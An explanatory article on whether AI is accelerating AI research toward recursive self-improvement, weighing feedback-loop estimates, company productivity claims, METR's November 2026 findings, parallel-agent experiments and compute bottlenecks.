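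Researchers at Anthropic said that Claude made them about four times as productive, after the company's models had gained about 16 points. That is a productivity gain of at most about 9% per point, since any help AI already gave at the start would lower the figure. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

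The 9% is probably too high, because it comes from people's impressions of their own work and counts a gain on some tasks as a gain in all research. In May 2026 METR criticised an earlier Anthropic report for relying on a similar survey, saying the survey had a small sample and gave little evidence about the overall risk.

In this model, a feedback loop too weak to sustain itself could still make progress more than twice as fast. At 9% per point, each gain in efficiency leads to a further gain about 0.56 times as large, which leads to another 0.56 times as large as that, and so on. Together, these gains total 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3, times the original gain.

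Naam thinks the feedback is much weaker. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (September 2026), he estimates that it would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. On Cunningham's figures, it would have to be less than twice as strong. Naam's earlier N² model treated the difficulty of designing a mind as a single unknown. In the new essay he uses data from AI companies, but he still has to assume how much research speeds up as models improve, which nobody outside those companies can measure well.

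### What the companies measure

In a September 2026 post, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Naam notes that Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of the tasks on Anthropic's chart, but that the chart showed none that AI had completed fully autonomously.

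OpenAI said in the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", able to do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. But Naam reports that, in OpenAI's own data, its models succeeded without help only 86% of the time on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. An automated researcher would have to complete many such tasks in a row, which is much harder.

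Anthropic had earlier found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress, but METR's investigation, published on 5 November, found that the pace had nearly doubled. METR put the overall acceleration at between 1.3-fold and 3-fold. It guessed that about 80% of the speedup came from AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, and the company's progress would speed up much less anyway. If AI makes half of a project's work 12 times as fast and doesn't affect the rest, the whole project goes only 1.8 times as fast. Much of the rest is waiting for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, leaving 10% for the final training of its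 models.

METR's finding is the best outside evidence so far, but other researchers can't check it properly. Infobae reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. The index also covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the improvement in other work, and the earlier comparison period may have been unusually slow. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions on the grounds that the details could help others go faster, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development* (2026). He agreed that AI was speeding up research but said it was hard to say by how much.

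*Iron Makes Iron*, a post by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, mentions critics who attribute Anthropic's progress to its fast-growing spending on compute. METR ruled out that explanation only for training compute. Anthropic also uses compute for experiments and for running AI researchers, and growth in those uses could explain part of the speedup.

Cunningham's model allows about a doubling of the pace from a loop that can't sustain itself, so METR's result doesn't show that a runaway has begun. It does count against the view that AI makes little difference to AI research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes it as a sign that fully automated self-improvement may be less than a year away if the trend continues. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but Infobae says METR had little confidence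 in this conclusion.

### More researchers, or better ones?

Once an AI system can do a researcher's job, a company can run thousands of copies. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought compares this to going from a single family doing AI research to a city the size of New York. He thinks even a thousand-fold leap in capabilities within a year is possible.

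That depends on how much the copies add to one another's work. Naam's follow-up essay, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, looks at experiments with many agents working in parallel. He finds that the agents get through a list of problems faster, but that the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. He acknowledges that few such experiments exist.

Some parts of the work also have little room for improvement. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, no amount of research can make it more than twice as fast on that chip. Similarly, if training has two stages that use equal amounts of compute and AI researchers can improve only one of them, even eliminating that stage's compute would only halve the total. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which progress speeds up for a while and then slows until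 AI can help with whatever is holding it back.

Experts still disagree about where this leads. In September 2026, more than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, published a paper on the pace of AI progress. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, the paper says that some tentative extrapolations show AI automating months-long research projects by mid-2028. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimated their own model and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

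In a reply summarised in the same post, Dwarkesh Patel compares AI research to mathematics. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and within a few years they were solving famous open problems by persistently trying a huge number of ideas. He expects the same approach to work on AI itself. It probably will where small experiments are enough to distinguish good ideas from bad ones. But checking a formal proof takes little compute, whereas an algorithm like the transformer shows its full advantage only at large scale. Finding the next such algorithm may therefore take automated researchers much of the compute that better algorithms are supposed to save.
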